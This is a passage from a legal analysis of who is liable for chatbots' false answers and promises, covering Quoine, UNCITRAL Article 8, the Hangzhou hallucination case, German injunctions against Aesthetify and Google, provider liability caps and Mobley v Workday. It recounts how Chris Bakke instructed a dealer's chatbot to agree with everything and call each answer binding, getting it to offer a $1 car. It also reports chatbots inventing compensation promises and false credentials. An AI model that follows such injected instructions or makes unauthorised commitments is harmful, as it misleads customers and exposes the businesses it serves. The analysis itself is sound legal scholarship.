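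The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen wanted his program to keep running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely but didn't rule them out. The morning after the trades, B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority held that only knowledge acquired before the contract counted. If Boonen had discovered the fault earlier and left the program running to profit from it, the result could have been different.

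### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the Singapore court, considered that email the most important evidence in the case. He agreed that there was no mistake at common law but would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the market conditions at the time. He thought the only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong, as B2C2 itself had said as soon as it looked at the trades.

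The majority called a similar test "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without a human checking the price first. Mance thought it more artificial to ask whether Boonen had predicted, months in advance, that only a mistake could lead to such a trade. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. In one of his examples, a mouse eats through the cable that carries prices to the platform, and it would be strange if one trader could then keep millions of dollars that any honest trader would recognise as a windfall.

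The judges disagreed partly about how much weight to give to certainty. If a court can reopen automated trades that look unreasonable afterwards, a trader can't safely resell what its program has bought. Mance answered that a court could refuse to cancel a trade if an innocent third party had already bought the assets. The majority's position is easier to defend for professional traders, who could have bargained for a right to review their trades, than for people who use a shop's chatbot.

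### Looking for the programmer behind a language model

In many chatbot disputes, only the company uses a program. The customer reads the answer before buying, so a court can ask what she knew rather than what a programmer knew. The company's mistake is harder to identify, because nobody there held any belief about that particular answer. On the majority's reasoning, the company may only have made a wrong assumption about how its software would behave, which does not undo a contract.

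The shop could reply that the majority held the traders to their programs' actions at least while those actions stayed "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". A shop that had instructed its chatbot to state a thirty-day limit could argue that ninety days was outside those parameters. But a model doesn't follow an instruction in its prompt as strictly as a deterministic program follows its code, so it is unclear whether the instruction would count as a programmed parameter.

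The programmer's role becomes an issue again when both sides use AI agents. Suppose a customer's shopping agent bargains with a shop's chatbot, gets 80% off and places the order before any human has seen the price. The engineers who trained the models didn't write either side's messages and may never have heard of the shop. The Singapore judges considered Boonen's state of mind because his choices determined the output, but that reason doesn't apply to these engineers.

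A court might look at the customer's instructions instead. If he told his agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the shop noticed, he had the exploitative purpose that the judges looked for in Boonen. The same may be true if he learned that the agent had found a faulty discount and let it keep ordering. But a customer who merely asked for the best price had no such purpose, even if any human would have seen that the price was wrong. Applied this way, the test would cover little besides deliberate exploitation. Mance's test would cover an obvious error like that, since it doesn't depend on what anyone foresaw.

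*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) criticises the majority for avoiding the question of non-deterministic systems. It also discusses two alternatives to the programmer test. Harsimar Dhanoa would focus on the party that chose and deployed the program and treat the programmer more like that party's lawyer. Vincent Ooi would make whoever deploys the software bear the risk of its failure, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

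Cheong and Zou themselves prefer statutes against unconscionable dealing. Australian consumer law, for example, allows a court to examine a company's whole "system of conduct", so the case need not depend on what one programmer knew. Such statutes would help customers exploited by an automated system more than companies trying to undo an overly generous promise made by their chatbot.

American law is more open to the company's argument. Stern and Greenwood summarise the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, under which a mistake about a "basic assumption", even one that isn't about a term, can be enough if it materially affects the exchange. The shop's belief that its chatbot would follow the returns policy might qualify. The shop would also have to show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake, and either that the customer had reason to know of it or that enforcing the contract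 would be unconscionable.

### Article 8 and three promises

The UN model law contains an optional rule for such cases. Article 7 determines whose act an automated output is, and Article 8 determines whether the other party to the contract can rely on it. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system produces. Under Article 8, the business escapes that risk only if it meets both of these conditions:

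- It could not reasonably have expected the output.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

For the first condition, a court considers what the business could reasonably have expected when the system produced the output, given the type of transaction and the usual practices. Its managers' actual expectations are not decisive. Participants in the drafting described unexpected outputs as those that would have led the business to refuse the contract, or to insist on fundamentally different terms, if it had known of them. The second condition covers customers who knew the output was unexpected and those who should have realised it was.

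If the business meets both conditions, the customer can't rely on the output. There may then be no contract, or the contract may lose one term and keep the rest. For example, a shop could disown a promise about returns without cancelling the sale of a coat.

The guide does not resolve one of the disputes in *Quoine*. It specifies when to judge the first condition but not the second, so a court would still have to decide whether an email sent the next morning counts toward the second.

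| Promise | Could the company reasonably have expected it? | Should the customer have known that it didn't? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety days to return a coat | Probably | No | The customer can rely on it |
| 80% off the price | Depends on the system and its history | Depends on the price and the conversation | Uncertain |
| A new car for $1 | Perhaps, since people try to trick chatbots | Yes | The company escapes, under Article 8 or the ordinary law |

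The ninety-day promise is the hardest to disown. Nothing in the answer would have made a reasonable customer suspicious, so the shop fails the second condition even if it can prove that the answer astonished all its staff. More plausible falsehoods are harder for a company to disown, and language models fill gaps with typical policies, which customers have the least reason to question.

An 80% discount can be an obvious error or a clearance sale. A British retailer faced this problem when its chatbot promised a customer 80% off, but no court ruling has been reported. At that rate, the £180 coat would cost £36, which is believable for the last one in an unpopular colour. It is much less believable if the shop is advertising the coat as new and the customer spent an hour pressing the chatbot for bigger and bigger discounts. Her messages would then be evidence that she knew the shop would not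 have agreed.

Before *Quoine*, the Singapore courts dealt with a clearer pricing error in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). An online seller had priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, about 98% off. The buyers knew it was an error, so they could not enforce the sale. A discount of 80% is closer to what shops sometimes offer, so a court would need more evidence that the customer knew the price was a mistake.

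The promise of a car for $1 also comes from a real incident. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not sell him the car, and no court ruled on the exchange. Bakke would have had a hopeless case, because the objective test concerns what the dealer appeared to intend, and he knew that no dealer sells a new car for $1. The chatbot's description of the offer as binding makes no difference, since Bakke had dictated those words himself.

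### When the company knows that its chatbot makes mistakes

Any company that installs a language model today knows that such systems sometimes produce false answers. The vendor probably warns of this in its documents, and the company may display a similar warning to its customers. It is therefore questionable whether the company can still claim that it could not reasonably have expected a false answer.

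Whether an output counts as unexpected depends on how precisely a court describes it. A shop may expect its chatbot to get a return period wrong sometimes without expecting it to promise ninety days to a particular customer. UNCITRAL's guide refers to the circumstances of "the particular action", which favours a narrow description. In *Quoine*, however, the majority considered it enough for a programmer to foresee the type of mistake, even without foreseeing its exact details. If a court applied the same approach to Article 8, companies would struggle to call any common kind of error unexpected.

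The company's records could also count against it. The guide treats information about a system's design and operation as relevant, though not decisive if the business couldn't readily understand it. If a shop's logs show the system giving a wrong answer in October, the shop would struggle to argue that the same answer was unexpected in December. A vendor's general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker evidence because it doesn't identify any particular error.

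Even if courts took the broad view of Article 8, a customer like Bakke, who knew that the promise of a car for $1 was not serious, could not enforce it. On that view, a dealer who expects people to try to trick its chatbot would fail the first condition, so Article 8 would not stop the customer from relying on the promise. But Article 8 leaves the ordinary law in place, and under the objective test there is no contract if the customer knows that the dealer isn't making the offer, however foreseeable the trick was.

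When a false statement is plausible, however, the customer doesn't know it is a mistake, so the company can't rely on the customer's knowledge to undo the contract. The American *Restatement* would lead to a similar result for a different reason. A party generally bears the risk of a mistake if it knows when making the contract that its knowledge is limited but treats that knowledge as sufficient. This describes a shop that lets a language model state its terms without checking the answers. Testing the chatbot carefully beforehand wouldn't obviously shift the remaining risk to the customer.

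### The campus that didn't exist

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has ruled on a promise that a language model invented. In June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and it described a campus that the university did not have. When he challenged the answer, the app replied that it was correct. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

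The court dismissed the claim, probably in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives that date and cites a court announcement from 29 December, while Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. The judgment was still not public in February 2026.

On the promise of compensation, the court held that an AI system can't form a legally binding intention because Chinese law doesn't recognise it as a person. It also found that the promise could not count as the developer's own. The app was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the developer had used it as a tool to communicate a decision to pay compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably treat the output of such an unpredictable system as a commitment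 by the developer.

The claim for the false information also failed. The court classified generative AI as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. It reasoned that a developer can't check every answer, and that the law requires effective measures to improve accuracy, not perfect results. This developer had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the conversation, and had adopted common industry safeguards. The court would expect more of services in areas such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

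The user had not proved a loss either. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court found that the false information had not affected his later decisions. The ruling on intention was important to his case because he could have won without proving a loss if the promise of 100,000 yuan had been binding.

Sixth Tone also reports that an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date for signing the agreement, but the deal never happened.

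### Whether the ruling would protect a company's support chatbot

Liang concludes from the Hangzhou case that AI providers "are not bound by hallucinated promises". That is too broad if it includes chatbots that companies use to answer their own customers. The Hangzhou developer offered an app for writing and finding information, and had not set it up to negotiate compensation. A shop, however, installs a support chatbot to tell customers its terms, so a court could easily find that the chatbot is a tool for communicating the shop's intentions, even if it sometimes gets them wrong.

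The court's reasons for excusing the developer's error also fit a shop less well. A general-purpose app has to answer questions on every subject, while a shop's chatbot mostly answers questions about a few policies the shop wrote. The shop can check those answers much more easily than an AI developer can check facts about every university. A customer who buys a coat because of a wrong answer may also suffer a loss, unlike the Hangzhou user.

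One part of the decision could still help the shop. If nobody can reasonably rely on a language model because its output is unpredictable, nobody can reasonably rely on a support chatbot either. But taken literally, this would let a company invite customers to use its chatbot and then disown any answer it disliked. The better reading is that whether reliance is reasonable depends on what the system is for and what it promises. A customer can reasonably believe a support chatbot about a return period, but if it promised her 100,000 yuan for finding a mistake, she would have good reason to check with a human first.

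The ruling is hardest to apply when one app has both functions. Suppose the Hangzhou user had asked the app how long he had to cancel his paid subscription, and it had wrongly answered ninety days. The model, the warnings and the developer would have been the same, but he would have been asking about the developer's own terms, through a paid service that it ran. The developer could no longer argue that the subject was unrelated to its business.

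## Liability for false answers without a contract or a proven loss

The man who sued over the invented campus in Hangzhou lost partly because the false answer had caused him no loss. In some areas of law, a court can order a company to stop making a false statement even if nobody has bought anything or lost money. German courts did this in 2026 in several cases where an AI system had generated the statement.

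### Who can demand an order to stop

*Unfair-competition law* bans misleading statements in business. In Germany, a misleading statement is unlawful if it could lead a consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made, so the claimant doesn't have to find a consumer who made such a decision. Competitors and registered consumer associations can sue. In the coat example, an association could ask the chatbot about returns, save the answer and take the shop to court without buying a coat.

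*Personality rights* protect people against false and damaging statements about themselves, and German courts extend a version of these rights to companies. The claimant is the person or company that the answer describes, who may never have used the system.

Under both kinds of law, the claimant usually starts by sending the company a warning letter and asking it to sign a *cease-and-desist declaration*, a promise to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement. If the company refuses, the claimant can ask for an injunction. In Germany, each breach of the injunction can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

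### The clinic's chatbot in Hamm

Aesthetify is a German company that offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, who star in their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination.

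On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered that they were. When asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and, in reply to a third question, "aesthetic treatments". The last two titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

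The website had never described the directors as specialists, but it had advertised that other current and former doctors held specialist titles in plastic surgery and dermatology. A language model could easily have transferred such a title to the directors, who were the two best-known doctors, although the court did not establish what caused the error.

A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. Before putting it back online, the company added an instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that suppressed the word "Facharzt". It admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but would not sign a declaration or pay the association's €260 in costs.

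Aesthetify argued in court that the answers were not its own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on any particular answer, and nobody could tell whether the cause was the question, the training data or a missing safeguard. An outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which were correct. Aesthetify also argued that it had no reason to expect the error, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles anyway.

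The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). It reasoned that a company can act through technical means, and that Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could influence its answers. The judges relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that assembled contracts from a customer's entries. That program also worked without a human decision in each case, and that court treated its output as an act of the company that provided it.

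The contract program was rule-based, unlike Aesthetify's chatbot. The Hamm judges considered this difference unimportant because in both cases the software handled the individual request on its own. A company facing an order to stop therefore can't improve its position by showing that its chatbot composes its own sentences.

To the court, the ease with which Aesthetify had corrected the chatbot was further proof that the company controlled it. This part of the reasoning is weaker, because a company that can easily block a false answer it knows about may not be able to block every false answer beforehand. But the result doesn't depend on this point, since the court held the company responsible for its own misleading statement, not for failing to supervise someone else.

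For the same reason, the judges did not need to decide whether the error was foreseeable, but they added that Aesthetify would have lost on that question too. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have tested the answer before launch. The court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. That issue would arise if someone obtained a promise the way Chris Bakke did from the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot.

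The law firm Härting advises companies to act quickly once they learn of such an error. Aesthetify did so and still lost, because under German law the risk of repetition normally remains until the company signs a declaration that it won't repeat the claim, even if it has already corrected the error. Signing is harder for a company that uses a language model than for one with a rule-based chatbot, because the first company can't be certain that its model will never make the claim again in other words.

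Under the order, Aesthetify can be fined only for *culpable* breaches, a limit that may help such companies. If the chatbot called the directors specialists again despite careful safeguards, the company could argue that it was not at fault. Carelessness was irrelevant to whether the court would issue the order, but it would be relevant to whether the company is fined for breaking it.

DLA Piper concludes that courts may "effectively" be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots. That describes the Hamm order well, but not claims for damages, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* still required proof of carelessness. DLA Piper also states in its headline that the doctors were held liable, but the defendant was their company.

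The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raised new questions about attributing a chatbot's false statements. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026. The Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled since. In November, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article warning insurance brokers about their own chatbots, still relied on the Hamm judgment.

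### Google's summaries in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

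The overview linked the publisher to unrelated companies and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. The publisher and a related company emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced similar text.

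On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I, or LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction the two companies wanted (case 26 O 869/26). It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the model had reworded the material and organised it into a direct answer, a list of typical tricks and advice on what to do. More importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The page listed as the overview's first source didn't mention the publisher.

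Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and relied on the lenient rules for search engines. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation of the law. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators can't investigate the claims on millions of websites they don't run.

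The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overviews. People can find their way around the internet with a list of links, so they don't need a summary as well. Google also doesn't have to investigate anyone else's website to check whether an overview matches the pages it is based on.

The EU's Digital Services Act separately protects *hosting* services, which store what their users post. Google could not use that protection either, because its own system, not a user, produced the false sentences. The court also pointed out that the lenient rules would have left the publisher with nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations, and Google would have had to remove the accusations only if they were obviously unlawful.

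The decision is less clear about when Google's responsibility begins. The judges thought Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to settle this because the publisher had complained. If later courts require a complaint first, the affected person will have to discover the false answer and bear any harm it does before they complain.

The overview had changed by the time of the judgment, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still issued the injunction because Google had signed no declaration and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again, reasoning that applies to almost any language model.

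The publisher lost on the overview's claim that it worked with a certain debt-collection company. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher had not shown that it was false. Google did have to provide evidence for the seriously damaging factual claims, such as that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had paid, and anonymous customer reviews were not sufficient evidence.

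*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google publicly opposed the decision. It remains unclear whether Google filed a formal appeal. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court of Munich and end there, because German law doesn't allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in proceedings for interim injunctions.

### Perfume comparisons in Berlin

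Four days after the Munich judgment, Regional Court Berlin II took a very different view of the same Google product and refused a perfume distributor an injunction (LG Berlin II, 2026, case 52 O 62/26 eV, 1 June 2026). The distributor had objected that Google's AI Overviews and its conversational AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands when users asked for "scent twins".

The distributor relied mainly on trade mark law, under which it had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges held that Google wasn't doing this. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is summarising other people's websites and doesn't expect Google to create content. They also held that Google doesn't control what a summary contains, because this depends on what others have published.

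| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False accusations of fraud | Brand names in lists of imitations |
| Law | Company's personality right | Trade mark and unfair-competition law |
| Whose content is the summary? | Google's | Other websites' |
| Does Google control it? | Yes, through its AI and algorithms | Not decisively |
| Result | Injunction, for the most part | No injunction |

The two results are compatible, because trade mark law has its own test for "use" and the Berlin dispute was about comparisons that other websites had also made, whereas the Munich overview contained accusations that no website had made. But the courts' reasons conflict on whether Google has enough influence over its summaries to be responsible for them, and on whether the average user sees a summary as Google's own answer or only as a digest of search results.

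The Munich view is more convincing where the model has added something false. A reader who believes she is reading a summary assumes that its claims come from the sources, so knowing how the feature works doesn't protect her. The Berlin view makes more sense for an accurate summary, where the person harmed can at least take action against the websites.

The distributor's unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete. The judges also found that Google promoted the imitations at most incidentally, because it wasn't paid for the links in its summaries. A consumer association would not have had to be a competitor to sue. A shop could hardly use the Berlin court's reasoning to defend its own chatbot, because customers ask that chatbot for the shop's terms, not a survey of other websites.

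Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the German decisions as a "convergence". He lists Munich, Hamm and two decisions from September 2025. In those two, a Frankfurt court accepted liability for false AI answers in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The Berlin decision, which he doesn't mention, shows that the courts don't fully agree.

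A more recent decision supports the Munich result. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the Regional Court of Aachen issued an interim injunction over answers in AI Mode about a doctor who had left a university hospital. In August 2026, a colleague discovered that searching for the doctor's name and the German word for being released from one's duties produced an account of a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. Because the doctor, like the publisher in Munich, had complained before going to court, the court did not have to decide whether Google is responsible before anyone complains.

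The Federal Court of Justice could settle part of this disagreement if it decides the Hamm case. But that case concerns a company's statements about itself on its own website, and the court could rule without mentioning search engines.

### What a warning can achieve

Many chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Its legal effect depends on the claim. In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, it can make reasonable reliance harder to prove. In a contract dispute, it can affect what a reasonable customer would have taken the company to promise. But a claimant seeking a court order to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on it. A warning also does little to protect a doctor whose name appears next to someone else's conviction, since many readers will remember the conviction but not the warning.

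Aesthetify argued that the public generally knows AI is unreliable. The Hamm judges disagreed, saying that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. The judges cited no evidence for this, and it may become less true as people gain experience with chatbots. They also argued, more convincingly, that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if it had thought they would disbelieve it.

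LG München I used a similar argument. Google's lawyers said users know they have to check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. They also applied a rule from press law that makes a newspaper responsible for a front-page headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be wrong. A menu behind three dots opened a box with more information, but readers had no particular reason to click on it.

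Correct information was also available in the Hamm case, in the doctors' profiles, and in *Moffatt*, where the chatbot's answer linked to the real policy. Both companies were still held liable. A company should therefore not expect a link to correct a false statement that the customer has no reason to doubt.

The Hangzhou court counted a developer's warnings in the developer's favour, but as evidence of care in running a general-purpose app. On a shop's chatbot, the warning "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so customers can't learn from it which answers to doubt or where to find the correct ones.

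These decisions suggest that a notice would be more effective if it appeared next to the answer and before the customer pays, not in the terms and conditions or behind a menu, although none of the courts had to rule on such a notice. It would name the subject and the text that takes priority, such as "Our returns page sets the return period. Check it before you buy." Timing also matters for services such as repairs under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015. What a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account, but it is subject to any qualification the trader gave the consumer on the same occasion.

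Even a notice like this could fail if the chatbot contradicts it, as MyCity did in New York, or if the shop advertises the chatbot as the quickest way to get reliable answers. If the shop knows that the chatbot often gets the return period wrong, a court may well ask why the shop let it answer that question.

### American and British regulators

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that a particular customer lost money. That test would cover a chatbot's false answer about refunds.

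Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can qualify a claim that would otherwise give the wrong impression, but it can't cure a false one. A shop could therefore explain next to the words "ninety days" that they apply only to members, but if the claim were false, adding that AI makes mistakes would not make it lawful.

The agency's best-known chatbot cases have focused on other issues. Its action against DoNotPay, which ended in an order in 2025, concerned advertisements for a "robot lawyer" that the company had not adequately tested. Later that year, the agency opened an inquiry into the effects of companion chatbots on children. In June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American decision comparable to the one in Hamm. The closest cases it found involved claims that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

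Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has addressed customer service more directly. Its 2026 guidance makes businesses as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, so the defence that Aesthetify tried is unlikely to succeed. Since April 2025, the authority has also been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a large retailer, such a fine is a much greater risk than one customer's claim for £180.

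### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be told clearly that it is one, no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026, a few months after the Hamm and Munich judgments. The rule is meant to prevent mistakes like that of the Cursor user who took an email from "Sam" for a message from a human.

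The duty falls on the system's *provider*, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it may therefore be the provider, even if an outside firm built it. Rule-based chatbots probably fall outside the duty, because the Act's definition of AI, like California's, covers only systems that infer how to produce their output.

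Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't excuse its false answers. The Act regulates whether customers know they are talking to an AI, not whether its answers are true, and Article 50 leaves other legal duties in place. The Munich court likewise noted that the Act's complaint procedure doesn't replace ordinary claims.

A disclosure could still affect whether a customer's reliance was reasonable, but not necessarily in the company's favour. If the Hamm judges are right that many people trust machines more than humans, a customer who learns that she is talking to an AI may be more likely to believe its statement about the ninety days.

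## How the loss is divided among deployer, vendor, model provider and insurer

A customer who wins her claim is usually paid by the deployer, because it is the only firm she has dealt with. The deployer can then try to recover what it paid from its vendor, model provider or an insurer. When the loss comes from a false answer about refunds, the standard contracts let the deployer recover little.

### What the model providers' terms allow

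A business that builds on a large provider's model normally accepts the provider's standard terms, unless it is big enough to negotiate. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies the model's outputs "as is", with no warranty of accuracy. Before using or sharing an output, the deployer must judge whether it suits the intended use and whether a human should review it. The deployer must also tell its own users, such as customers of a shop's help desk, that factual statements in the outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy".

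OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses makes the deployer "solely responsible" for its use of the outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. OpenAI promises that the service will work broadly as its documentation describes. A shop could rely on that promise if a technical fault removed the shop's instructions from every prompt, but an ordinary false answer is unlikely to breach it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each cap their total liability at what the deployer paid them in the previous twelve months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic lists no such exception, though its cap applies only as far as the law permits.

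The main exception to the caps is the *indemnity*, a promise to cover what someone else owes a third party. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover business customers against claims that an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Anthropic gives a similar indemnity. Neither company indemnifies customers who relied on a false answer.

The deployer also indemnifies the model provider. OpenAI's agreement requires the deployer to cover third-party claims related to its application or content, and the cap doesn't limit this obligation. If the customer with the coat sued OpenAI over the shop's chatbot and won, the shop would probably have to reimburse OpenAI in full. Anthropic requires deployers to cover only claims related to the data they or their users put into the model, or to prohibited uses. But a shop's returns page is data that the shop puts into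 the model, so Anthropic might argue that the indemnity also covers a dispute over a misquoted returns page.

### A false refund policy that costs $400,000

Suppose a retailer's chatbot falsely tells customers that they can return sale items for a full refund. Two thousand of them rely on the answer, and the retailer has to pay each of them $200, or $400,000 in total. The retailer paid its model provider $5,000 a month, so a liability cap of twelve months' fees is $60,000. Even if it recovers the full $60,000, the retailer bears $340,000, or 85% of the loss.

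The retailer will probably bear more, because the cap is only the most it can recover from the provider. To recover anything, it first has to prove that the provider broke the contract or was negligent, which is hard when the outputs come "as is". The provider can also argue that refunds to the retailer's customers are an indirect loss. If the retailer can't prove its case, or the provider's argument succeeds, the retailer pays the whole $400,000.

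A vendor between the retailer and the model provider may not reduce the retailer's loss by much, because software vendors also commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If the retailer pays a vendor $60,000 a year, and the vendor pays $15,000 of that to the model provider, the vendor can recover at most $15,000 from the provider and the retailer still bears at least $340,000 of the loss. The retailer is better off if the vendor has made a specific promise, such as that the chatbot will quote refund terms only from approved text. Such a promise gives the retailer a breach it can prove and a reason to negotiate a higher cap for that breach.

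A liability cap based on fees has little to do with the harm a false answer can cause. Providers generally charge by the amount of text their models process, so an answer about a $20,000 car costs the deployer about as much as an answer about a $20 shirt.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and claims against the vendor

The caps bind only the parties to the contract, so a customer could claim her full loss from the vendor or the model provider if the law gave her a claim against them. For negligent misrepresentation, she would have to show that a firm she had never dealt with owed her a duty of care, and courts have not settled whether it would. Job applicants in the United States have tried a different legal argument.

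Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the case from February 2023, when Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

The federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in Mobley v. Workday but allowed the claims that Workday's software had a discriminatory effect. She accepted that employers might have delegated part of their hiring to Workday, since its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process by recommending some candidates" and rejecting others. The alleged agent is the company, not its software, so the theory doesn't conflict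 with the rule that a program can't be a legal agent.

One objection to treating Workday as an employer's agent is that a principal must control its agent, and employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it, and that employers keep that right because they can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. On this view, a vendor is an agent if it takes a real part in the decision, but not if it only supplies a database.

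Fact-finding in the case is still at an early stage. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let applicants over forty join the age claim against Workday as a group. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a federal judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject further class claims that could cover millions.

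Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the group. It also points out that applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

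Even if Mobley wins, the result will be hard to apply to a false refund policy. His claim depends on the words "any agent" in the discrimination statutes, and the law on sales and refunds doesn't generally treat a seller's agent as the seller. The reasoning could still influence a court deciding whether a vendor owes customers a duty of care. A vendor that runs a shop's whole help desk and decides refund claims has taken over one of the shop's functions, much as Workday allegedly did for employers, while a firm that sells access to a general-purpose model has not.

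### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, lets injured people claim against manufacturers without proving carelessness. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model provider might be liable too. A contract can't exclude this liability to the injured person.

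The directive compensates for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss does not by itself create liability, so the directive does not help a customer who misses a €200 refund because of a false promise.

The position could differ if a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer that a lamp was safe to use in the shower, and she was electrocuted. Even then, a claim might fail because the recitals also state that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether the dangerous answer was a defect in the software or merely wrong information.

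A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful for financial losses. In ordinary damages claims, it would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output. This would have made it easier to connect fault with harm, potentially including purely financial loss where national law allowed compensation for it. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and later withdrew it. Customers in the EU therefore still depend on national contract and tort law for such claims.

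### When a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing

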